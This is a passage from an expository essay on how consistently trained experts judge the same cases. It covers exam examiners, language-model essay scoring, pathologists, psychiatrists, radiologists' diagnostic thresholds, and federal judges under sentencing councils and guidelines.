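If the differences in history follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the marks on a 100-mark paper were more than 15 marks away from the principal examiner's. The examiners may have been less careful than in a real exam season, because they had less at stake and nobody was monitoring them with seeds. But the researchers had already excluded examiners whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic. That removed 14 of the 59 people recruited for English literature and none of the mathematics examiners.

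The study also included team leaders, whom boards choose partly for the quality of their marking and who probably spend more time with the principal examiner. If closer contact passes on a standard, team leaders should mark more like the principal than ordinary examiners do. Yet both groups were more lenient than the principal by the same amount, an average of 2% of the marks. Team leaders' marks, whether higher or lower, were typically 6.6% away from the principal's, compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners.

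Examiners' marks were closer to their group's median than to the principal's mark. On the history paper in the table, the standard deviation was 10.2% around the median and 14.8% around the principal's mark. Some of this difference arises because each examiner's mark helps to set the median. But the principal may also have marked to a different standard. Holmes and colleagues could not rule out that the principals' standards had drifted in the eight months or so between the exam season and the marking.

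More recent evidence is less informative. When a member of parliament asked about the adequacy of exam marking, Ofqual (2025) replied that marking was "generally good" and referred to its published research, but gave no newer figures. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer 2025 exams. But schools and students choose which marks to challenge, and they requested reviews for only 2.7% of GCSE components, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*.

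In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues looked at answers on which examiners agreed especially little, to find out why they disagreed. Some disagreements are errors, where an examiner breaks the procedure or loses concentration. Others arise because examiners are unsure what the student meant, which was more common in biology, or what the question is supposed to assess, which was more common in English language. Ofqual accepts that when examiners are unsure in either of these ways, an answer can have more than one legitimate mark. Uncertainty about what to assess is close to a difference in standards, and checking examiners more often will not remove it.

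### What training changes

Comparing examiners in England with Diederich's readers can't show what training does, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Nearly all the examiners teach or used to teach, and they mark set questions using a mark scheme. Experiments on training give more direct evidence.

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) followed 16 raters, half of them experienced, on a test that placed students in English classes at UCLA. All 16 rated essays from a pool of 60 before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterward, the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but the raters still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concludes that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at getting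 different raters to give the same score. Since all the raters took the training, practice may account for some of the improvement.

Eckes, who studies language testing, cites research in which differences in severity persisted in groups of raters over three years.

Employers face a similar problem when managers rate their staff. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed several ways of training such raters. Warning them about common errors, such as leniency, produced inconsistent results. *Teaching raters to see* describes another method, frame-of-reference training, in which trainers show examples of performance at different levels, have people make practice ratings, give them feedback and discuss their reasons with them. Exam boards do something similar before marking begins.

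Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled over four times as many studies as the 1994 review and found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. "Accurate" here means close to experts' ratings, so the result doesn't show that the ratings were right. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores. A rater who marks everyone two points too low can still get a perfect score on this measure. This fits what Cushing Weigle found with essays. Training seems to help people put work in the right order more than it helps them agree on how high or low to score it.

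Training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect. Perhaps surgeons already agree about what a good knot looks like, though a trial this small could also have missed a modest benefit.

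It is less clear how long the effect lasts. *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) compared trained and untrained raters immediately after training and again after two weeks without practice, and found that training brought ratings closer to the experts'. Two weeks is short compared with an exam season and the year's gap that follows, though boards retrain their examiners for every new paper.

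Differences in severity are the easiest kind of disagreement to remove without teaching examiners anything. If an examiner marks everything two points low, someone can add two points. Another way is to split each student's answers among several examiners, so that harsh and lenient marks partly cancel. In simulations by Holmes and colleagues, this reduced the spread of total marks by about 10%.

In comparative judgment, an expert reads two essays and says which is better instead of marking each on a scale, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. With enough of these choices, a statistician can rank all the essays, using the same kind of formula that turns people's choices into scores for a reward model. Ofqual compared this method with traditional marking and with having examiners rank a set of essays directly. All three produced very similar rankings, so the mark scheme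 is probably not what makes experts prefer one essay to another. But a board cannot tell from a ranking where a pass should begin, and a combined ranking can hide a good deal of disagreement between individual judges.

### What a detailed mark scheme gives up

Examiners agree most on questions that require little judgment. In an earlier report of the same name, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) found that exact agreement with the definitive mark falls steeply as questions carry more marks. In physics, where most questions are short and fairly objective, examiners gave the definitive mark to about 95% of some 2.2 million seeds in 2015. A board could probably raise agreement in English by setting shorter, more objective questions.

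Suppose students write an essay on whether Lady Macbeth is to blame for King Duncan's murder. One mark scheme reserves the top marks for a "convincing and original argument". Another gives one mark for each relevant quotation, each literary device the student names and each fact about Shakespeare's time. Two examiners using the second scheme will almost always agree. But they will have to give a student who lists ten quotations without making an argument more marks than one who argues brilliantly from a single scene, so teachers will soon train their students to write lists.

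Ofqual accepts some disagreement for this reason, and Rhead and colleagues warn against holding all subjects to one standard of consistency. Agreement can rise because examiners have learned to judge essays alike or because the board now asks them to use less judgment. Anyone writing instructions for people who rate a language model's answers faces the same choice between teaching raters to judge alike and leaving them less to judge.

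### How closely language models match examiners

Researchers usually compare models with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains that this measure penalises large disagreements more heavily. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

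Agreement between models and people varies widely. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which it ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and often fell below the 0.70 usually required for automated scoring in real exams. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A synthesis can only cover models that researchers have had time to study, so the low figures may be a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

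These numbers mean little unless we know how well people agree on the same essays. A kappa of 0.65 would be poor if two trained examiners reach 0.90, but excellent if they reach 0.60. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) describes an earlier system, trained to score essays, whose scores correlated with human graders' scores about as well as two human graders' scores did with each other. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) collects 890 measurements of agreement on ten short-answer questions for children. It takes into account how well people agreed on each question, and its conclusion about the models is less favourable.

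*Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested models whose weights anyone can download, without first showing them any marked essays. Much like human raters, the models ranked the essays fairly well but misjudged the level. To correct this, the researchers used 100 essays with human scores to work out where each mark on the six-point scale should begin, which is roughly what standardisation scripts do for examiners. If a model can already rank essays, it may need very little feedback to learn a board's scale.

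However, their correction also took each essay's length into account. Human markers may give longer essays higher marks because better writers have more to say, or because length itself impresses them. In either case, adding length to the formula improves its match with their marks. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work, and Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI system is assessing the right thing. A student who found out that length counted could raise their mark by padding the essay, and nobody could foresee this from the system's record of agreement with past examiners.

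## Do clinicians with the same training reach the same diagnosis?

Whether a tumour is present does not depend on what experts think, unlike the mark an essay deserves, but doctors still agree more closely on some questions than on others. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, three pathologists examined breast tumours from 405 patients. Pairs of pathologists agreed 97.3% of the time (kappa 0.92) on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which a stain makes visible. They agreed 74.8% of the time (kappa 0.58) on the tumour's grade, which is a judgment of how abnormal the cells look. The same pathologists judged the same tumours, so the difference comes from the question they were asked.

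### Moles, melanomas and breast biopsies

Joann Elmore, a doctor and researcher, once had a skin biopsy that got three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) measured how much such readings vary. They gave each of 187 pathologists in ten American states a set of 48 skin biopsies, one glass slide per biopsy. At least 36 pathologists examined each slide, and together they used an average of ten different terms to describe it.

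The researchers sorted these terms into five classes by the treatment each calls for. Class I is a harmless mole that needs nothing further, and class V is a thicker invasive melanoma. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without being told they had seen them before. A panel of three experienced specialists had also discussed every case and settled on a diagnosis. The table shows how often two readings put a slide in the same class. The class comes from the first reading in the first two comparisons and from the panel in the last.

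| Class | Same pathologist, months later | Two different pathologists | Pathologist and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (harmless mole) | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II (moderately abnormal mole) | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III (severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the top layer of skin) | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV (thin invasive melanoma) | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V (thicker invasive melanoma) | 83% | 77% | 72% |
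| All slides | 67% | 55% | 52% |

Two pathologists disagreed on the class 45% of the time, and a single pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 33% of the time, about three quarters as often. The average kappa was 0.42 between two pathologists and 0.57 between two readings by the same pathologist.

Some of the remaining disagreement runs in one direction. When the panel put a slide in class II, the other pathologists put it in class I 63% of the time and in a higher class only 13% of the time. The panel seems to have drawn the line between harmless and worrying moles in a different place. The other pathologists' habits may suit their ordinary work, where about 83% of these biopsies are class I, compared with only 10% in the test.

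Elmore's group had earlier run a similar test with 115 pathologists and 240 breast biopsies. The pathologists agreed with a panel of three specialists on 96% of readings of invasive cancer and 87% of readings of harmless tissue. For ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, the figure was 84%. For atypia, in which cells look unusual but are not cancer, it was 48%. Before they discussed the slides, all three specialists had agreed on only 75% of them.

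Pathologists also have trouble repeating their own diagnoses of atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new way of imaging tissue, cites results from pathologists who looked again, months later, at biopsies they had already diagnosed. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of carcinomas in situ and 53% of biopsies with atypia.

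Both of Elmore's tests deliberately included many difficult slides, so their overall figures overstate how often doctors disagree in practice. With the usual mix of cases, the panels would confirm an estimated 82.8% of skin diagnoses and, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, 92.3% of breast diagnoses. This is reassuring for most patients, but less so for women diagnosed with breast atypia, because the panel would have called 53.6% of those diagnoses too serious and 8.6% not serious enough.

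### What two psychiatrists hear

Psychiatrists rely mostly on what patients tell them and how patients behave, and the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the symptoms that each diagnosis requires. About fifty years ago, according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, a joint project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. Partly in response, the manual's third edition introduced explicit criteria to make psychiatrists' diagnoses more consistent.

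Before the fifth edition came out in 2013, researchers tested its criteria at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the results. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Each then completed a computer checklist of symptoms. The researchers measured agreement on 23 diagnoses, including these:

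| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at single sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Autism spectrum disorder, in children | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
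| Major depressive disorder, in adults | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, in adults | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

The researchers called kappas of 0.40 to 0.59 "good" (they are "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale), those from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", and anything lower "unacceptable". Three diagnoses fell into the lowest group, and the manual's editors substantially revised or dropped them, according to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*.

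Depression was common in these clinics, so rarity cannot explain its low kappa. In Houston, clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients and kappa was 0.25, which implies that the two clinicians agreed on about 65% of patients, compared with 54% by chance alone. When one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so only about half the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from the patients. David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the manual, noted in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient may have changed by the time the second clinician met them. Patients also tell different people different things. In many of the trials for the previous edition, two clinicians watched the same videotaped interview, which removes both problems. The criteria for major depression hadn't changed since then, so the new trials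 tested the same criteria more strictly. No clinician interviewed the same patient twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the clinicians and how much from the patients.

Clinicians also differed in how they diagnosed patients whose symptoms fit several disorders. Suppose a veteran sleeps badly, worries constantly, drinks too much and has lost interest in everything since a bomb attack. One clinician may diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, generalised anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder explains all the symptoms. They agree on the first diagnosis and disagree on the other three, even if they heard the same story. The researchers suggest that this may explain why kappa was high for post-traumatic stress disorder and lower for other diagnoses at the same site.

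The third edition handled such cases by ranking the disorders, so that a higher-ranked diagnosis overrode a lower one. Later editors removed much of this ranking because it discarded useful information about patients. They accepted less agreement between clinicians in exchange for a fuller description, a trade-off exam boards also face when deciding how detailed to make a mark scheme.

### Lines drawn across a continuum

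Clinicians disagree most about cases in the middle of a range. There are many degrees of abnormality between a harmless mole and a melanoma, and pathologists drew the boundaries between classes. Doctors who see nearly the same thing therefore sometimes classify it differently.

In lung cancer, pathologists estimate what percentage of tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, and cut-offs at 1% and 50% sort patients into groups. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 cases. Their estimates differed by only 8 percentage points on average, but in a quarter of comparisons they put the patient in different groups. Estimates of 48% and 52%, for example, are nearly the same but fall in different groups. Training pathologists to estimate more precisely would help somewhat. Reporting the percentage itself would keep the information lost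 by grouping.

### Discussing a case until everyone agrees

Doctors can also settle their disagreements by adjudication, in which several specialists judge each case alone and then discuss the disputed ones until they agree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tried this with diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause people with diabetes to lose their sight. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed.

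The discussion changed the majority-vote grade on 113 photographs, making it more severe on 97 of them. In the final grades, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. Each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of these, and their majority vote had found 88%. So for about one in eight of these photographs, most of the specialists had to change their minds.

A consensus may be closer to the truth than the separate opinions, or it may just be more uniform. Krause and colleagues' results show some of both. Common mistakes were overlooking microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease, and mistaking dust on the camera lens for disease. A colleague can correct either mistake by pointing to the spot, much as the instruction sheet for chick sexers told novices where to look. A colleague can also check for dust by looking at other photographs from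 the same camera, because it tends to show up on many of them.

But the specialists also disagreed about where one grade ends and the next begins, such as whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The published definitions didn't settle this, so the specialists worked out more precise ones. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

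They also had to decide how close fatty deposits must be to the centre of the retina to count as a sign of macular swelling. Some of the specialists had been using twice the distance others did. For the photographs in the final test, they agreed on the shorter distance, one diameter of the optic disc. The standard was two diameters for another set, which the researchers used to adjust their AI model. A deposit one and a half diameters away would therefore count as a sign of swelling in the second set but not in the first, so agreeing on a distance makes the labels within a set consistent without making them more accurate.

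The AI results provide some evidence that the discussion also corrected real mistakes. Krause and colleagues trained a model on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary, undiscussed grades, and used only 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose its settings. An earlier model had used images so coarse that a microaneurysm filled one pixel or less. The researchers tried finer images and measured the probability that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. Finer images raised this probability from 95.2% to 98.4% when the adjudicated grades were the standard, but by only about one percentage point when the standard was the specialists' majority vote.

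We would expect this if the majority had missed real microaneurysms, since a model that detected them would then be marked wrong. It isn't proof, because the adjudicated grades had also guided the choice of settings, and nobody followed the patients to see whose disease got worse. Elmore's group also had no evidence that the panel's breast diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the diagnoses of the pathologists it judged. For skin biopsies, the group tried replacing the panel's diagnosis with the most common one among all the pathologists, or among those with special training. More than 40% of readings for classes II, III and IV still disagreed with the reference.

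### Two doctors who see the same thing

Doctors can also make different decisions even when they fully agree on what is on the slide and what to call it, because some are more willing than others to risk missing a disease.

Suppose two doctors look at chest X-rays from 100 patients and have to decide whom to treat for pneumonia. They are equally skilled, and for every patient they arrive at the same correct estimate of the chance of pneumonia. Doctor A thinks that missing a case is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. Doctor B thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is R times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above

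1 / (1 + R)

This gives a threshold of 10% for Doctor A and 50% for Doctor B.

| Number of patients | Chance of pneumonia | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | treats | treats |
| 30 | 20% | treats | does not treat |
| 60 | 5% | does not treat | does not treat |

They make the same decision for 70 patients. Doctor A treats 40% of the patients and Doctor B treats 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.58 of them. Kappa is then

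(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

which is about what the field trials found for depression. On average, Doctor A will miss 3 of the 17 patients with pneumonia and treat 26 healthy people. Doctor B will miss 9 and treat 2. Each is doing the right thing given how bad they think each mistake is.

More practice with X-rays would not make these two doctors' decisions agree, because neither is misreading the films. If asked for the chance of pneumonia instead of a decision, they would give the same answer. But a model trained on their decisions would get conflicting labels for 30 patients, and could not learn from those labels that the doctors agreed about what the films showed.

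A model also needs a threshold, which someone has to choose. Krause and colleagues set theirs low because a screening test should miss as little disease as possible. Their model found 97% of the photographs with at least moderate disease, while three ophthalmologists each found 75% or 76%. It also raised false alarms on nearly 8% of the other photographs, compared with 1% to 2.5% for the doctors. These differences can't be seen from the weighted kappas with the adjudicated grades, which were 0.84 for the model and 0.80 to 0.84 for the doctors.

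### Skill or caution?

In real hospitals, doctors differ in both skill and threshold for diagnosis, and the two are hard to tell apart. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises an attempt to separate them by the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022). They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is working, so radiologists at the same place and time get similar patients. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for how often they diagnose pneumonia to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

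The economists found that among these radiologists, those who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within a few days. If the radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague with similar patients, and still misses more cases, must be less skilled. Chan and his co-authors think that less skilled radiologists diagnose more people because they know they might be missing something and consider a miss much worse than an unnecessary treatment.

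To separate the two influences, the economists had to make further assumptions about the information radiologists get from an X-ray. In their model, if all radiologists were equally skilled, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all weighed the two mistakes the same way instead, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, with no significant effect on misses.

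On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, with most between 5.6 and 7.9. By the formula above, most had thresholds between about 11% and 15%, much closer together than those of Doctors A and B. In the example, doctors at either end of this range would treat the same 40 patients. Different thresholds alone can produce a low kappa, but among these radiologists, differences in skill seem to have mattered more.

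This may not be true of every specialty. American mammogram readers vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* gives rates among women without cancer of 5.1% for a reader at the better end of the range and 17.3% for one at the worse end. The researchers assumed that readers who raise more false alarms also catch more cancers, as American screening data suggested and as we would expect if readers differed in caution. But in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a study of salivary gland scans, two of the six examiners were both worse at telling cancers from harmless lumps and more inclined to call a lump cancer. They resemble the less skilled radiologists, though six examiners are too few to generalize from.

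### What more practice or a common rule would change

Experience seems to help, but not by much. In the breast study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Pathologists whose main job was at an academic medical centre agreed 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those with no academic post. Chan and colleagues also found that older radiologists, and those who read more chest X-rays, were generally more skilled. These comparisons are observational, and hospitals may send more cases to their best readers. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports, even though the reports were shorter, so part of their apparent skill may be effort.

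Telling doctors to use the same threshold can make diagnosis worse, though it is easier than improving their skill. The economists simulated a rule that gave every radiologist the threshold that would be best if all were equally skilled. Unnecessary diagnoses fell but missed ones rose, and the overall result was worse because the less skilled radiologists could no longer make up for their uncertainty by being careful. In another simulation, they raised the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill and let everyone keep their own view of how bad each kind of mistake was. Both kinds of error fell. The simulation shows that such an improvement in skill would help more than a uniform threshold, but not that any course could produce it.

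A supervisor who notices only that a doctor diagnoses pneumonia unusually often could therefore give the wrong correction. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, a study of how clinicians respond to feedback on their diagnoses, one participant said that doctors often treat patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". If the doctor reads X-rays well but is choosing to be careful, the supervisor should talk about the drawbacks of unnecessary treatment. But the doctor may instead find the X-rays hard to read, and need help with that first.

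## Can judges learn to sentence alike?

A radiologist who misses a case of pneumonia may find out within days, but if a judge sends a robber to prison for ten years when eight would have been right, nothing that happens later could show the mistake. Judges do share laws, training and colleagues, though, which might bring their sentences closer together.

To see how close they were, Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, had 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentence the same defendants on paper. The judges read presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's history. Twenty were real reports with the names changed, which the researchers chose because they were ordinary for the region. These are four of them:

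| Crime | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |
| Securities fraud | 2 years in prison, $2,500 fine | 2 years' probation, $15,000 fine | $2,500 fine |

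In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. In 12 of those, they disagreed even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. Judges may have taken less care because no real person would serve these sentences, and a few of the sentences were unlawful. But judges with at least five years on the bench disagreed just as widely, even about kinds of crime they often dealt with. Every judge read the same report on each case, so the experiment did not capture the disagreement that arises when probation officers describe similar offenders differently.

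A fixed correction, like the points added to a harsh examiner's marks, would not work here, because few of these judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges by severity in each of 13 cases, and 29 judges had an average rank within three places of the middle. Yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another. Only three of the 50 stayed near one end of the ranking throughout.

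*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) examined the sources of such disagreement in a national survey of 208 federal judges, who gave sentences in 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. These facts explained 45% of the variation in prison time, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained another 21%. Most of the remaining 34% came from judges giving different weight to the same fact. They disagreed most about how much worse robbery is than fraud.

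The judges also had different aims. In one fraud case, 38% said they mainly wanted to rehabilitate the offender, 30% to deter other people and 26% to deter this offender from doing it again. A majority chose the same goal in only 4 of the 16 cases. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public gave the longest prison terms. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a goal to justify the sentence. But if the goals were genuine, much of the disagreement was a difference in standards.

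### Asking colleagues first

Some federal courts tried to reduce disagreement through sentencing councils, in which a judge hears what colleagues would do in a case before deciding alone. *Sentencing Councils* (Diamond and Zeisel, 1975) examines disparity, the difference between judges' sentences for similar offenders, in two of these courts, Chicago and Brooklyn.

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) covers those two courts and Detroit. Its researchers compared sentences from before and after each council began, using records from the 1950s and 1960s. For each of several crimes, they looked at how much prison terms varied, how much periods of supervision varied, and how often judges chose prison. This gave them 30 comparisons:

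| Court | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The researchers had not expected disparity to increase in any court. They suggest that the courts differed because their councils worked differently. Chicago's judges could hear from all their colleagues and wanted to reach a consensus. In Brooklyn, three judges got through many cases quickly while other judges waited in line, and nobody seemed troubled by disagreement. Brooklyn's meetings may have shown judges how far apart they were without giving them a reason to move closer. The researchers also concluded that councils can polarise judges' attitudes, because disparity rose and fell more after the councils began, especially in Chicago and Brooklyn. These conclusions are tentative, as the researchers say, because the study covered only three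 courts and the explanation came after the results.

The Second Circuit experiment gives separate evidence about the Brooklyn council. The ten Brooklyn judges who took part all had at least two years' experience of councils, but they sentenced the paper defendants without one. In the extortion case, their prison terms ranged from 5 to 15 years. So even if the council had been bringing their sentences closer in the cases they discussed, they had not learned to judge new cases alike. Unlike the retina specialists, who had to keep talking until they agreed, a Brooklyn judge could listen to the others and then impose the original sentence.

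*Sentencing Councils in the Federal Courts* (Phillips, 1980) suggests that judges may disagree because of their beliefs, not because they fail to communicate. (Phillips also did the initial research for the Federal Judicial Center, so this is not independent evidence.) He proposed guideline sentences instead, and would have required judges to justify any departure from them.

### A grid with 258 boxes

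Congress chose a stricter version of this remedy. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, a judge looked up each sentence in a grid of 258 boxes. The row depended on how serious the crime was, and the column on the offender's criminal record. Each box gave a narrow range, with the top about 25% above the bottom, so a range starting at 100 months would end at about 125. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons.

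*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) tested whether this worked. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges in one courthouse can be compared much as the radiologists were. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

The gap fell by a third as a percentage but by only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer (from an average of about 29 months to about 35, judging by these figures). Anderson and colleagues also did not measure the effect of parole, which had let many prisoners out early before the reform abolished it. If prisoners had been serving two-thirds of their sentences, for example, the old gap would have been about 3.3 months actually spent in prison, less than the gap under the guidelines.

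Averages, however, hide much of the disagreement that the guidelines were meant to remove. Suppose one judge gives robbers six years and fraudsters two, while another gives everyone four. If they see equal numbers of each, their averages are identical, though they disagree by two years in every case. The Second Circuit judges disagreed largely in this way. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" for this reason. They also used random assignment, and they credit the guidelines with "modest but meaningful success". But they found no improvement in some kinds of case, and some regional differences grew, particularly for drug trafficking.

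Rules for judges can also shift the decision to prosecutors. Anderson and colleagues point out that one prosecutor may choose a charge with a ten-year minimum, where another would charge the same person in a way that leads to five years. Two judges who then apply the law identically will give very different sentences.

### What happened when judges no longer had to obey

A sentencing grid, like a set of written principles for an AI model, can produce consistent decisions without teaching anyone to weigh a case. We can find out whether judges have learned a standard or are only obeying it by removing the obligation and seeing what they do. The Supreme Court removed the obligation in 2005, when *United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory.

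Disparity between judges then rose, according to several studies cited in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019). One of these, by the legal scholar Crystal Yang (2014), found that it doubled. Yang also found that judges appointed after the decision followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the binding version. So working under binding guidelines may have left judges with a habit of following them, just as training in a high-spending region left doctors with a lasting habit.

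More recently, the US Sentencing Commission compared judges within 30 cities using sentences from 2005 to 2017. Lee reports in Law360 that one Philadelphia judge's sentences averaged more than 20% above the city's average and another's around 40% below it. The spread in Manhattan was nearly as wide. As with Diederich's 53 readers, the extremes exaggerate how much typical judges differ.

In Oklahoma City, judges' sentences became more alike but further from the guidelines. Law360 reports that the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge there shrank from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17. Over the same period, their average sentence went from 1% below the guideline minimum to more than 19% below it. The judges may have come to share a more lenient standard than the official one. But there were only six or seven of them, so replacing one or two could have had the same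 effect.

Alabama made the opposite change. It had no guidelines until 2006, when it introduced voluntary ones, and in 2013 it made them binding for many nonviolent crimes. Edwards and colleagues studied 221,934 sentences by 355 judges there. Under the voluntary guidelines, judges had to fill in a worksheet that recommended a sentence, but they could ignore the recommendation. Average sentences fell by about seven months, with the clearest change among judges of middling severity. When the guidelines became binding, sentences fell by almost two years, the harshest judges changed most, and disparity between judges fell substantially. A recommendation alone seems to have been enough to change how judges near the middle sentenced, while the harshest judges mostly changed when they were required to follow the guidelines.

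### Two weeks of economics

A course might change how judges think about punishment in general, which neither councils nor guidelines tried to do. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, studied an intensive two-week economics course. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the course in the 1970s, and almost half of federal judges attended it. The paper linked attendance to published appeal-court opinions and to about a million criminal sentences.

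After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, reached more conservative verdicts in economic cases and ruled against regulators more often. Judges who had attended also gave more and longer prison sentences. They chose to attend, so they may already have leaned this way, but that would not easily explain why their opinions changed afterwards.

In only two weeks, the course taught judges general ideas, such as that longer sentences deter people from crime by giving them more to lose. The judges then seem to have applied these ideas to cases their teachers had never seen. This is much closer to teaching judgment than giving judges a grid to look up, as the guidelines did.

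A course that changes how judges sentence need not make them agree. If half the judges in a courthouse take a course that makes them harsher and the other half don't, the two groups' sentences may end up further apart. The change also doesn't show that the judges' judgment improved, since a course taught by criminologists who doubt that long sentences deter anyone might have made the same judges more lenient.

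### When identical sentences are unfair

Critics of guidelines object that offenders differ in ways no grid records. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender raising young children. Many people would spare her prison for a crime that would normally lead to it. A childless offender guilty of the same crime might find that unfair, and caring for children has no clear connection to the law's stated purposes of sentencing. A judge with discretion has to decide whether the children should affect the sentence, but under a grid that leaves them out, they can't.

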